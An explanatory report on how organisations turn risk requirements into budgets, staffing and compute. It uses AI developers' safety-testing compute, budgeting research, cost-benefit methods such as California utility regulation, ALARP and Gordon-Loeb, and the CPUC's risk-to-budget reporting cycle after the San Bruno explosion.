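# How organisations' risk requirements translate into budgets, staffing and compute allocation

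## From a risk requirement to money, staff and computing time

Organisations that run hazardous operations work under risk requirements, which are rules, licence conditions, standards or internal policies that oblige them to assess, limit or reduce a risk. For example, an electricity utility has to limit the chance that its lines start fires, and a hospital has to keep enough nurses on a ward. Meeting these requirements takes money, people and time. At the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (AI developers), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it also takes compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips. Developers usually measure compute in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), but they also count the operations the chips perform or the money they cost.

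A commitment is a public promise that an organisation has no legal duty to make. OpenAI made one when it pledged 20 percent of its compute to a safety team that, according to Fortune (2024), then struggled to get enough. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a licence condition, but a company that breaks a commitment mostly risks embarrassment, and perhaps the loss of staff or customers who took the promise seriously. A developer that writes a public promise into its internal rules has also created a requirement for its own staff. For both requirements and commitments, the practical test is funded follow-through, meaning that the organisation assigned resources to the work and the people doing it used them.

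Organisations allocate those resources in several ways. A capital budget pays for things that last for years, such as a sea wall, a flight simulator or a hall full of chips. An operating budget pays the year's running costs, such as wages, electricity, repairs and rented computing time. A headcount limit caps the number of posts a manager may fill, so a team with money to spare may still be unable to hire. A compute allocation sets how many chips or chip-hours a team may use. A developer that owns its chips has paid for them out of the capital budget, so a team's use of them does not appear in its operating budget unless the company charges teams an internal price. Approved spending, the amount a budget allows for a purpose, can differ from actual spending, the amount the organisation later spends on it.

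### The steps between requirement and result

Seven steps lie between a requirement and a lower risk, and the people who decide change along the way.

| Step | Who usually decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the requirement | Lawyers, compliance and safety staff | A narrow reading leaves out hazards that the drafters had in mind |
| List the tasks | Engineers and safety specialists | The list omits repeat work, such as a second test after a repair |
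| Estimate the resources | The team's manager, with finance staff | The estimate covers money and forgets scarce skills, chips or time |
| Win approval against rival claims | Senior executives or the board | Executives approve half the money and leave the task list as it was |
| Deliver the resources | Recruiters, purchasing staff, managers of the computing cluster | Posts stay empty, or the chips go to other work |
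| Use them | The team and its line managers | Managers lend the safety staff to a product launch |
| Check the outcome | Internal auditors, the board, regulators | Auditors count money spent or documents filed and never measure the risk |

Anything omitted at one step is also missing from the later ones. If the engineers forget the second test, nobody estimates its cost or approves it, and the auditor may not notice, because the auditor is probably working from the same list. Approval is the best-documented step, since boards keep minutes and finance departments keep ledgers. But hiring, delivery and use all come later, so an approved budget doesn't prove that the work took place, though outsiders may be tempted to treat it as proof.

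### An invented example

Suppose an AI developer's board requires the company to test every major model for dangerous capabilities before release, and the company plans one such model this year. Its lawyers and safety staff define "major" and "release", including whether a model used only by employees counts as released. The testing team lists its tasks: build the tests, run them, have specialists read the results, and repeat the tests whenever engineers change the model. The team's manager then estimates that the work needs 10 staff at $500,000 each per year, 400,000 chip-hours at $2.50 each, and three weeks in the release schedule.

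10 × $500,000 + 400,000 × $2.50 = $5 million + $1 million = $6 million

The three weeks are an additional cost that the budget doesn't include, but they could be the most expensive item if a rival launches during that time.

The executives approve the full $6 million and the team hires its 10 people. Then a product launch needs chips, and the testers receive only 150,000 chip-hours over the three weeks, or 37.5 percent of the plan. Three weeks is 504 hours, so the plan called for about 794 chips running day and night, and the team had the equivalent of 298. At that rate the tests would take eight weeks. Management could postpone the launch by five weeks or find more chips, but it releases the model on time with the tests unfinished.

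The company spent $5 million on staff and $375,000 on compute, about 90 percent of the approved sum. A finance officer would see a modest saving and almost nothing wrong in the accounts, even though the company has not met the risk requirement it budgeted for.

The 37.5 percent figure still needs careful interpretation, because managers who expect cuts may ask for more than they need. A team that had padded its request might finish every important test on 150,000 chip-hours. The example assumes the estimate is honest. At a real company, one would also have to know which tests the team completed, which cannot be determined from chip-hours alone.

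### Why compute behaves unlike money

A company short of cash can often borrow it, but chips take months to order and install. At any given moment, therefore, the chip-hours one team uses are unavailable to other teams. Unused chip-hours also can't be saved for later.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects the compute shortage to last. At an event covered in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, he said there will not be "enough compute in the world to satisfy all the demand". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a company video in which he explained that demand for products such as image generation makes it hard for OpenAI to launch new features and invest in research. Brockman has a reason to stress scarcity, since OpenAI is spending heavily on data centres, and Gizmodo took the video partly as a justification for that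 spending. Still, his claim that products and research compete for compute is plausible, because both use the same pool of chips, as safety testing presumably does.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a pool works from day to day at Meta. It covers two research clusters with about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs, the type of chip on which most AI training runs. Each project has a quota of GPUs. Researchers submit jobs, and a scheduling program starts them in an order of priority that depends partly on the project's allocation and the age of the job. After two hours a job may lose its chips to another job, and no job runs for longer than seven days. The clusters ran at 83 and 85 percent of capacity on average. Meta's engineers regarded them as fully loaded, and any downtime produced long queues.

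The quota in this system is a maximum. A testing team with a quota of 800 GPUs may use up to 800, but there is no guarantee that 800 will be free when the model is ready. A large job needs all of its GPUs at once, so the team cannot start on half of them and add the rest later. A job that loses its GPUs midway has to repeat any work done since it last saved its progress.

Moving chips from one use to another takes very little time. *Aryl* (2022) presents a scheduler that lends servers between the cluster that answers users' requests and the cluster that trains models. In a small trial, stopping a job, saving its progress and restarting it on other servers took 63 seconds on average. The developer of the Laguna models built a scheduler that finds room for a job in under a minute, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). When a higher-priority job needs chips, the scheduler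 displaces the jobs whose interruption wastes the least work. People set the priorities beforehand, and changing one can shift a million dollars' worth of chip time without the meetings and signatures a company normally needs to move that much money between departments. These engineering papers show how fast chips can move, but not how often managers take them from safety teams.

Outsiders would have trouble seeing how a developer divides its computing time between testing safeguards and improving products. Company accounts give totals for equipment and for research, and no general accounting rule makes a developer break down its chip-hours by purpose. Even the company's internal records may not help much. Kokolis and colleagues could report that jobs on 4,000 or more GPUs made up less than 1 percent of jobs and used 12 percent of the GPU resources, because a scheduler automatically logs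 that sort of information. But the log records whether a job tested a safeguard or improved a product only if somebody labelled it, and few figures on the division have been published.

### Budgets that start from last year's figures

The testing team would still have needed its $6 million if chips had been plentiful, and most budgets start from what each department had the year before. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic account of this in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964). According to a summary on the website Contemporary Thinkers, he argued that the process by which a government decides who gets what is political, not economic. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) explain two ideas from this line of work that became standard. The "base" is last year's allocation, which everyone takes as the starting point. The "fair share" is the expectation that departments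 will divide any increase fairly equally.

A budget based on last year's spending doesn't include the cost of a new requirement. Suppose the invented developer spent $2 million on testing last year and now needs to do testing that costs $6 million. A 10 percent rise might look generous compared with what other departments got, but it would give the team only $2.2 million. Once the full $6 million is in the budget, basing the next budget on it helps the team, because nobody has to justify the whole sum again.

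Jones and Baumgartner also report that this incremental model was heavily criticised on theoretical, methodological and empirical grounds. Later evidence supports part of it. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found that budgets in many Western democracies mostly change little but occasionally change a great deal. The changes follow a power function, a distribution in which very large changes are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. The pattern held under both parliamentary and presidential systems, and in most of them it was stronger for increases than for decreases. A new requirement can therefore be funded in one large increase, though this is unlikely in an ordinary year.

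Companies seem to have a similar habit to governments. In *How to put your money where your strategy is*, an article from the consultancy McKinsey, which sells advice on such matters, Hall, Lovallo and Musters (2012) wrote that most companies give the same business units the same resources year after year. An academic paper, *Unpacking the inertia in resource allocation adjustments of multi‐business firms* (Lindlbauer, Kor and Singh, 2025), argues that the problem grows when a company operates in several unrelated industries, because headquarters then has more complicated information to digest and is further from the work.

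*Resource re-allocation capabilities in internal capital markets* covers several thousand firms over 18 years. Firms that moved more money between units tended to be more profitable, except where the moves were most extreme, but the study cannot prove causality. Profit is also a poor guide to safety. A company that moves resources easily can fund a new risk requirement within weeks, but it can withdraw that funding just as quickly.

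### Formal policy and daily practice

The invented developer approved everything and then let the chips go, which slow budgets do not explain. An idea from sociology fits the case better. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguish an organisation's formal structure (its offices, posts, programmes and stated policies) from its staff's daily work. They argue that organisations adopt much of this structure to conform to laws, professional norms and public opinion, and they mention safety as one of the issues. The structure gives an organisation legitimacy, which brings resources and better odds of survival, whether or not the work improves.

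When a rule of this kind gets in the way of efficiency, the organisation could resist it, admit that its structure does not suit the work, or promise reform later, but each of these would lose it legitimacy or support. So it keeps the structure and lets the work proceed independently of it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals and avoid looking closely. Activity takes the place of results, so that hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, treat patients rather than cure them. Inspection becomes a ceremony. A "logic of confidence", the shared assumption that everyone else is doing their job properly, holds the organisation together.

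Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud. Committed staff often make things work informally, and the invented testers might well borrow chips overnight from a friendly team. Their paper is theoretical, and its examples are mostly organisations such as schools and hospitals, whose output is hard to evaluate. They expect formal structure to match the actual work more closely where outsiders can easily judge the product. Safety testing is probably more like schooling than manufacturing in this respect, because a customer cannot tell from the finished model how thorough the tests were.

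Decoupling need not be deliberate either. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where responses arose locally, without coordination across the firm, some were intentional and others emerged without a plan. The invented shortfall could easily be unplanned. One manager raised the priority of the product launch, the scheduler displaced the tests, and nobody decided to break the board's rule. A penalty for bad faith would do little to prevent this, but a rule that only a named executive may displace safety jobs might do more.

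More resources close the gap between policy and practice only if people use them as the policy intends, and even then the policy may be the wrong one. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this second problem a gap between means and ends. For example, the testers could receive all 400,000 chip-hours and finish every test on the list, yet miss the dangerous capability because the tests cannot detect it. From a review of existing research, Bromley and Powell judge this form of decoupling to be more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. It arises where the link between an activity and its goal is hard to see. Attempts to monitor the activity then make the organisation more complicated, keep it constantly reforming and often draw resources away from its core goals.

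Research on corporate social responsibility has run into the same difficulty. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for research to move from asking whether companies carry out their programmes to asking how those programmes affect the environment and society. An auditor who counted the invented developer's completed tests would catch the missing chip-hours but would still pass the useless tests.

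## How reducing a risk is priced and ranked against other spending

A safety team competes with other departments for money, so it usually has to show what the spending would achieve. The calculation starts from the expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its cost. An event with a 2 percent chance of happening in any year and a cost of $500 million has an expected loss of $10 million a year. This figure is an average, because the organisation loses nothing in most years and $500 million in a year when the event happens.

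A measure that makes the event less likely or less damaging lowers the expected loss, and that reduction is the measure's benefit. The benefit-cost ratio is the benefit divided by the measure's cost. A ratio above 1 means the measure reduces the expected loss by more than it costs.

Suppose an organisation can choose between two measures, each lasting ten years. Measure A costs $50 million and cuts the yearly chance of a harmful event from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Measure B costs $15 million and cuts it to 1 percent.

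A: (0.02 − 0.005) × $500 million × 10 = $75 million, and 75 ÷ 50 = 1.5

B: (0.02 − 0.01) × $500 million × 10 = $50 million, and 50 ÷ 15 = 3.3

Both measures pass, but the organisation needs only one, so it should also compare A's extra benefit over B with its extra cost. Choosing A instead of B adds $25 million of benefit for an extra $35 million, a ratio of 0.7. On these figures the organisation should choose B, although A leaves only half as much risk as B. An engineer who presents only A, with its ratio of 1.5, could win approval for a measure that a comparison with B would have ruled out.

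These calculations value a loss avoided ten years from now the same as one avoided today. Analysts normally discount later benefits, which tends to make safety measures look less worthwhile because their costs come first. If the benefits arrive at the end of each year, A's ratio falls to 1.28 at a discount rate of 3 percent, 1.05 at 7 percent and 0.92 at 10 percent.

Using different discount rates for costs and benefits distorts the ratio further. *Prepared Testimony of Eric Borden and Courtney Lane* (2023), given for The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a Californian consumer group, challenges two Sempra-owned utilities that discounted risk reduction at 3 percent but left their costs in undiscounted 2021 dollars. Borden and Lane wanted both discounted at the companies' cost of capital. They cited a US Environmental Protection Agency warning that a low enough rate for benefits can justify nearly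 any policy.

The cost of a risk-reduction measure should include all the resources it uses, such as staff time, and any delay it causes. At an AI developer, it would also include the extra compute that a safeguard uses.

### California's move from scores to dollars

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides how much the state's large electricity and gas companies may collect from customers, and therefore how much they can spend on preventing fires and explosions. The companies support their requests with risk calculations in periodic filings. The CPUC defines risk as the likelihood of an event times its consequences, which is the expected loss. The difficulty has been combining deaths, power cuts and financial damage into a single total.

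The method in CPUC's *Phase Two Decision Adopting Safety Model Assessment Proceeding (S-MAP) Settlement Agreement* (2018) used points. For each type of harm, a utility set a range from the smallest to the largest plausible amount, converted the expected harm to a position between 0 and 100 within that range, and multiplied it by a weight. The sum was the risk score. Utilities then compared measures by "risk spend efficiency":

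risk spend efficiency = (risk score before the measure − risk score after it) ÷ cost of the measure

The CPUC required utilities to give safety a weight of at least 40 percent unless they could justify a lower one. It acknowledged that specialists inside each utility chose the weights largely by subjective judgement.

CPUC has published an illustration that values the same event by points and by dollars:

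| Harm | Amount | Range | Weight | Points | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | 0 to 100 | 50% | 10 | $200 million, at $10 million each |
| Minutes of lost power, summed over customers | 500 million | 0 to 2 billion | 25% | 6.25 | $1.25 billion, at $2.50 each |
| Financial loss | $1 billion | 0 to $2 billion | 25% | 12.5 | $1 billion |
| Total | | | | 28.75 | $2.45 billion |

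The scoring implies dollar values that nobody wrote down. A financial loss of $2 billion scores 25 points, so a point is worth $80 million. Each death scores half a point, or $40 million. If the utility had set the top of the range at 50 deaths instead of 100, each death would have counted for $80 million. The switch to dollars also makes lost power count for more than deaths. Deaths fall from 35 percent of the score to 8 percent of the dollar total, while lost power rises from 22 percent to 51 percent.

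Those numbers are invented, but the utilities' own filings had a similar problem. According to CPUC's *Phase II Decision Adopting Modifications to the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2022), recent filings implied a value of about $100 million per life, roughly ten times the figures in published guidance. This made some safety measures look better than they otherwise would. CPUC therefore abolished the points and the 40 percent minimum, and told utilities to state consequences in dollars.

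Utilities now price deaths using the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $118 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, the group would pay $11.8 million, the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2021, to prevent one expected death. A utility may choose another value within a federal health department range, $5.4 million to $17.5 million for 2021, if it justifies the choice and shows how the ratio changes. It may count a serious injury as a quarter of a death, or use a finer scale where it has the data.

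The new formula divides the present value of the benefits by the present value of the costs. The old formula could rank measures, but it could not show whether any of them was worth its cost. CPUC's *Staff White Paper on Benefit-Cost Ratio Methodology* (2026) gives the example of an efficiency of 10,000, which means nothing unless the reader knows the scale.

Some of the dollar values are still weak. In 2022 the recommended calculator could not accurately estimate the cost of power cuts longer than sixteen hours. CPUC staff found no suitable standard for interruptions to gas supply, so utilities carried over the value implied by their old risk scores.

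### Ranking measures within a budget

The ratio also depends on how much risk reduction the analyst credits to each measure. A new measure should get credit only for the risk it removes beyond what existing work, such as trimming trees near power lines, already removes. If a utility has approved one measure and wants to add a second, the second measure's benefit is the benefit of both together minus the benefit of the first, so a second measure that prevents the same fires as the first adds little.

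The way an analyst counts savings on upkeep can change which measure ranks first. In a hypothetical example from CPUC staff, burying a power line costs $100 million, removes $240 million of risk and saves $56 million in upkeep. Fitting insulated wire costs $50 million, removes $100 million of risk and saves $35 million. If the analyst subtracts the savings from the cost, the benefit-cost ratios are 5.45 for burial and 6.67 for insulated wire. If the analyst adds the savings to the benefits instead, the ratios are 2.96 and 2.70. Each measure is worth buying under either method, but a utility that can afford only one would choose insulated wire under the first method and burial under the second. Staff recommend adding savings to the benefits, partly because subtracting large savings can leave a cost of zero or less, which makes the ratio meaningless.

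When money is limited, the same paper recommends funding measures in order of their ratios until the budget runs out. This removes roughly the most risk possible for a fixed sum when each project is small compared with the budget. Staff argue that it always removes the most, but it can fail to when projects are large. With $50 million and only measures A and B to choose from, an organisation that ranks by ratio would buy B, remove $50 million of risk and leave $35 million unspent. Buying A would remove $75 million. B is still the better choice if the organisation can use the other $35 million well elsewhere. Since its August 2025 decision, CPUC has required utilities to work out the best combination of measures at four budget levels, from 85 to 100 percent of their forecast spending.

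A low ratio doesn't release a company from a legal requirement. CPUC staff say that the ratio can be used to decide which optional measures to fund, while for mandatory measures it should help regulators improve the rules. Energy Central (2025) reported that in December 2025 the regulator limited one programme for burying power lines to projects with a ratio of at least 1. Elsewhere, utilities must rank their measures by ratio but may depart from the ranking if they give a reason, such as scarce labour or long construction times. The Sempra companies told CPUC that they had considered the earlier efficiency scores but had not let them determine their choices, because data were limited and many inputs came from expert judgement.

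### Losses that fall on other people

So far the organisation has counted the whole $500 million as its own loss. If it would bear only 30 percent, with neighbours, customers or taxpayers bearing the rest, the ratios change:

A: 0.30 × $75 million ÷ $50 million = 0.45

B: 0.30 × $50 million ÷ $15 million = 1.0

The company would now reject A and have no financial reason to prefer B to doing nothing, though the danger is the same as before. This can happen even where the law makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, because bankruptcy limits the loss of a company worth $150 million to 30 percent of a $500 million claim. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Compulsory insurance can restore some of the incentive to reduce risk, if the insurer charges more for a higher risk.

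A regulator can also make the company count other people's losses in its calculations, as California does for deaths and power cuts. However, California's utilities may prefer an expensive measure even when a cheaper one has a better ratio of benefit to cost, because customers pay for the measures the regulator approves and shareholders earn a return on the capital invested.

### Reasonable practicability in Britain

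British safety law is weighted in favour of spending to reduce risk. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed. The mine's owner had a defence if securing the roadway was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could refuse a measure only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Coal Board had the burden of proof and lost.

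Engineers and regulators now call the resulting standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A cost slightly above the benefit does not excuse a company from acting; the cost must be grossly disproportionate. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has set no general figure for gross disproportion. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, it suggested that costs could reach three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested a factor of two where the risk was low and ten where it was high.

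This test could reverse the choice between A and B. A costs $35 million more than B and provides $25 million more benefit. The extra cost is 1.4 times the extra benefit, which is not grossly disproportionate by any of those factors. If the loss is harm to people, a British company would probably have to buy A. With a factor of three, it would have to pay up to $75 million for that improvement. The comparison also excludes the company's finances, so lacking the budget is not a valid reason to refuse.

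Economists can fairly object, in the case of a public budget, that money spent at 1.4 times the benefit might save more lives elsewhere. But a private company that saves the $35 million will not necessarily spend it on safety elsewhere. The factor also leaves a margin for error where the company estimating the risk is the one that would have to pay to reduce it.

California's regulator, the CPUC, has considered a version of this approach. It described a full ALARP framework as having three parts: limits that separate intolerable, intermediate and broadly acceptable risks; a ratio for gross disproportion; and curves showing how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. It left all three for later proceedings.

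### The US price of a radiation dose

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) prices radiation harm per person-rem, which is a dose of one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. The NRC valued a person-rem at $1,000 from the 1970s and at $2,000 from 1995. Its 2022 revision, published as NUREG-1530, raised the figure to $5,200 in 2014 dollars. The NRC calculated this by multiplying the value of a statistical life, about $9 million, by the estimated chance that one rem causes a fatal cancer, about 5.8 in 10,000.

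Suppose a new filter would lower the expected dose to people around a plant by 20 person-rem a year for 20 years. At $5,200 per person-rem, the health benefit of avoiding those 400 person-rem is about $2.1 million before discounting. That benefit alone would not justify a filter that cost $10 million, but analysts also count the land and property it would protect from contamination.

The method assumes that harm rises in proportion to dose, even at very low doses, which some radiation scientists dispute. NRC staff may use the price in cost-benefit analysis only for improvements beyond "adequate protection" of the public. If a plant needs a measure to reach that level, the operator has to pay for it, whatever it costs.

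### The Gordon-Loeb model of security spending

Managers who set budgets for computer security sometimes hear that they should never spend more than about 37 percent of the expected loss. The rule comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In their model, a firm that spends nothing has a probability v of a breach that would cost it L. Spending an amount z lowers the probability to S(z). The firm chooses z to make its net benefit as large as possible:

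net benefit = (v − S(z)) × L − z

Spending to reduce a risk should stop when the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before and that no finite budget removes the risk completely. For two families of curves relating spending to risk that fit these assumptions, they proved that the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 36.8 percent, of the expected loss before any spending.

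A short argument shows where the limit comes from. Let h be the proportion of the remaining probability that the last dollar removes. At the best level of spending, h × S(z) × L = 1. If every earlier dollar removed at least the same proportion, the starting probability v must have been at least S(z) × e^(hz). Putting the two together gives

z ÷ (vL) ≤ hz × e^(−hz)

and the right-hand side is never more than 1/e, whatever the value of hz. The proof therefore needs more than diminishing returns in absolute terms. Later dollars must not remove a larger *proportion* of the remaining risk than earlier ones.

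Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit held for all curves that met their original assumptions. Jan Willemson (2006) showed that it does not by constructing a curve on which the best level of spending reaches 50 percent of the expected loss. After relaxing the assumptions slightly, he found cases close to 100 percent. Kjell Hausken (2006) found that the limit also fails for other types of curve, including one on which initial spending reduces risk only a little. Security spending could plausibly follow such a curve, because a partly built monitoring system may catch almost nothing.

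Measure A also exceeds the limit if there is no alternative. The expected loss over ten years is $100 million, and spending $50 million on A to remove $75 million of it is worthwhile. A is a single purchase, which the model's smooth curve cannot represent. Once B is available, the best choice costs $15 million, which is within the limit.

Even where the 37 percent figure applies, it is a maximum, and a firm that treated it as a target would usually overspend. The model also covers only one firm in one period, assumes the firm cares only about its average losses, and excludes catastrophic losses. A 2015 extension by Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added losses that fall on others, which raise the level of spending that is best for society.

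### Guessed probabilities and losses without a ceiling

All these methods need a probability, but there is little evidence for estimating one when events are rare. An event with a true yearly chance of 2 percent has an 82 percent chance of not happening in a given decade, so an organisation learns very little from ten years without one. Measure A removes three quarters of the risk, so before discounting it pays for itself only if the starting chance is above 1.33 percent a year. No organisation could distinguish 1.33 percent from 2 percent using its own history. The probability is even harder to estimate for an AI developer worried about a type of accident that has never happened.

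The analyst can at least report that threshold. Two executives who put the yearly chance at 3 percent and 5 percent can then agree to buy A without settling their disagreement, provided no better alternative is available. If one says 0.5 percent and the other 3 percent, they need to argue about whether the chance is above the threshold, which the calculation can't settle.

CPUC has studied whether wildfire losses follow a power law, under which the average loss can be infinite. In the simplest version, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m ÷ x)^a, where m is the smallest loss and a describes how quickly large losses become rare. If a is above 1, the average loss is a × m ÷ (a − 1). With a smallest loss of $100 million, the average is $300 million when a is 1.5 and $1.1 billion when a is 1.1. If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite, so any measure that made such a loss slightly less likely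 would have an infinite benefit, and the benefit-cost ratio could not rank these measures. Analysts can cap the loss, for example at the value of everything that could burn, but the result then depends heavily on the cap.

Averaging also equates a 1 percent chance of losing $500 million with a certain loss of $5 million, which is unwise for a company that the larger loss would destroy. Southern California Edison, a large California utility, wanted these questions answered before the move from scores to dollars. CPUC replied that the old scores had the same problems and went ahead. Since 2025 it has required utilities to present risk as a range of outcomes and their probabilities. TURN opposed the 2025 requirement, arguing that probability distributions were the wrong way to address uncertainty and that extreme outcomes were of limited use in the framework.

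One alternative is to set a maximum level of risk that applies regardless of the ratio. The regulator has not yet adopted one. Its 2025 decision defined risk tolerance but declined to set a formal standard, and a proceeding opened on 30 April 2026 will reconsider the question, according to Energy Central's *New Rulemakings at the CPUC*.

Edison also objected that putting a value on life raises ethical issues. CPUC answered that the old scores had always valued lives and that publishing a figure made the valuation visible. The reply is persuasive, since any organisation with a limited budget turns down some measures that would save lives. A company that refuses to spend $50 million to prevent two expected deaths has in effect valued each life at less than $25 million, even if nobody there would say so. But this implied value is only as reliable as the estimate of deaths prevented. If the measure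 might prevent anywhere from 0.2 to 20 deaths, the refusal implies a limit between $2.5 million and $250 million per life, and the company's critics can learn almost nothing from that range about how it values safety.

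## How a periodic risk review is tied to a budget

A ranking of safety measures affects spending only if the people who set the budget see it before the budget is final. One way to ensure this is to require an organisation to review its risks on a fixed schedule, shortly before it asks for money. California's gas and electricity utilities have worked this way for about ten years, and most of the documents are public because a regulator runs the system. AI developers have also begun to publish periodic risk reports, but nobody outside the companies uses them to set a budget.

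### The San Bruno explosion

On 9 September 2010 a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The pipeline belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the main utility in northern and central California. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, traced the rupture to a defective seam in pipe laid in 1956 and criticised PG&E's inspection programme for missing the defect.

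CPUC also hired auditors from Overland Consulting to compare what PG&E had spent on the upkeep of its gas pipelines with the amounts built into customers' rates. Overland reported in December 2011 that between 1997 and 2010 PG&E had spent about $39 million less than its rates allowed for on operating and maintaining its gas transmission system, and about $93 million less on capital projects. From 1999 to 2010, the gas transmission business took in about $430 million more than it needed to earn its authorised profit.

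These figures don't prove that the unspent money would have replaced the pipe that burst. The amounts in a Californian rate case are mostly forecasts, which CPUC uses to set prices, and a company that does the work for less can usually keep the difference until the next case. This rewards skipping work as much as doing it efficiently, and the accounts look the same either way. PG&E didn't start sending CPUC annual spending reports until 2011.

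In 2015 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) penalised Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) $1.6 billion, including $850 million that shareholders had to pay towards gas pipeline safety. By then state law had made safety the top priority for gas companies and required the CPUC to develop formal procedures for considering safety in electricity rate cases. The CPUC responded mainly with a December 2014 decision that made risk part of the budget cycle.

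### The documents in the cycle

| Document | Contents | Reviewer | What follows from a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk filing (Risk Assessment and Mitigation Phase), every four years | The main safety risks, possible measures, their costs and benefit-cost ratios | CPUC's safety staff, then consumer groups and other parties | The utility must respond to the criticisms in its rate case |
| General rate case, a year later | The revenue the utility wants and the work it would pay for | The CPUC commissioners, after hearing from the parties | CPUC can approve less money or different work |
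| Risk Spending Accountability Report, every year | Approved and actual spending, with reasons for the differences | CPUC's energy staff | Staff describe large differences in a letter, and critics can use them in the next rate case |
| Risk Mitigation Accountability Report, adopted in 2025 | The risk reduction and cost forecast in the rate case, beside later results | CPUC's safety staff and the parties | CPUC has left this for later |

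According to CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Refine the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2026), a utility starts with a register of everything that could go badly wrong. It ranks the entries by the harm they could do to people and analyses the top 40 percent more fully. After a public workshop, it decides which risks to include in the filing. It then divides the equipment behind each risk into groups, estimates the risk in each group before and after a proposed measure, and calculates the measure's benefit-cost ratio.

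The risk filing does not bring in any money. PG&E submitted its last one in May 2024, then filed its rate case in May 2025 for rates starting in January 2027. The next risk filing is due in 2028, so PG&E would ordinarily include a hazard it discovers in 2026 in that filing and fund the work through rates starting in 2031. It can act sooner because special accounts let it record some costs outside the approved budget and seek to recover them from customers later.

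CPUC's safety staff have too little time to evaluate risk filings. The schedule gives them 110 days, and CPUC has had to extend the deadline for every filing since 2020, generally by about two months. The utility then has two months less to correct its calculations before the rate case. The commissioners can also be late. They decided PG&E's case for the period starting in 2023 in November of that year, so the company worked for most of the first year without knowing what they would approve.

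### Checking the spending

The spending report exists partly because section 591 of California's Public Utilities Code requires a utility to tell CPUC each year about any money meant for maintenance, safety or reliability that it has redirected to another purpose. It may still move the money, and the annual report gives the utility's reasons for doing so.

The disclosure comes late. CPUC's list of reports shows that PG&E filed its 2019 report on 30 March 2020, so CPUC may not have learned of money moved in January 2019 until almost 15 months later. Staff then needed time to ask questions and write their letter. Two small gas companies, Alpine Natural Gas and West Coast Gas, have never filed a report because CPUC's earlier decisions did not name them. CPUC is now considering whether to require them to file.

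A spending report can be accurate and still not show that work is unfinished. Suppose the CPUC approves $100 million for insulated wire on 100 miles of power line, which should remove $300 million of risk. The utility spends $95 million, 5 percent below plan, but finishes only 70 miles. If every mile is equally dangerous, the work has removed only $210 million of risk, and the benefit-cost ratio has fallen from 3.0 to 2.2.

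CPUC proposed a report on risk reduction in the same 2014 decision that created the rest of the cycle. According to *An Approach for Including Risk Mitigation Accountability Reporting into RDF* (Raphaelson, 2024), a consultant's study for CPUC, the commission discussed the report again in 2016, called detailed requirements "premature" in 2019, and told utilities to put some of the information into other reports in the meantime. Raphaelson found that each existing report served its own purpose, that none gave a complete picture of risk, cost and benefit, and that they often did not show how much risk remained.

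### The August 2025 decision

CPUC's *Phase 4 Decision* (2025) finally adopted guidelines for the missing report. The utility must compare the forecasts in the rate case decision with what it actually spent and with a new estimate of the risk it removed, based on the work it did. It must also put a monetary value on the fires, explosions and other events that occurred, and explain why it thinks any improvement came from its own measures rather than luck or the weather.

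The Sempra companies, which supply gas and electricity in southern California, correctly objected that nobody can know the true reduction in risk, so the report would compare one estimate with another. Southern California Edison added that for something as rare as a dam failure, the tables of actual events would be full of zeros. CPUC replied that a utility could still explain what it had learned. The reports should at least reveal unfinished work, as in the 70-mile example, since anyone can count miles of wire, but they will be much weaker evidence that the wire prevented a fire.

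The accuracy of the estimates also depends on where the utility does the work. The Public Advocates Office (2026), a state body that represents customers before CPUC, criticised PG&E for spreading the risk on a section of power line evenly along its length. For example, if a 10-mile section carried $10 million of risk, with $8 million of it on two miles through dry forest, PG&E's method would estimate that burying any two miles removed $2 million of risk. Burying two of the safer miles would actually remove $500,000, and burying the two forest miles would remove $8 million. A company that relied on these estimates would have no reason to bury the forest miles first.

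The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) now requires utilities to break programmes into smaller units of work that auditors can check for time, place, cost and risk reduction. The Public Advocates Office wants the commission to also require a risk estimate for the exact location of the work.

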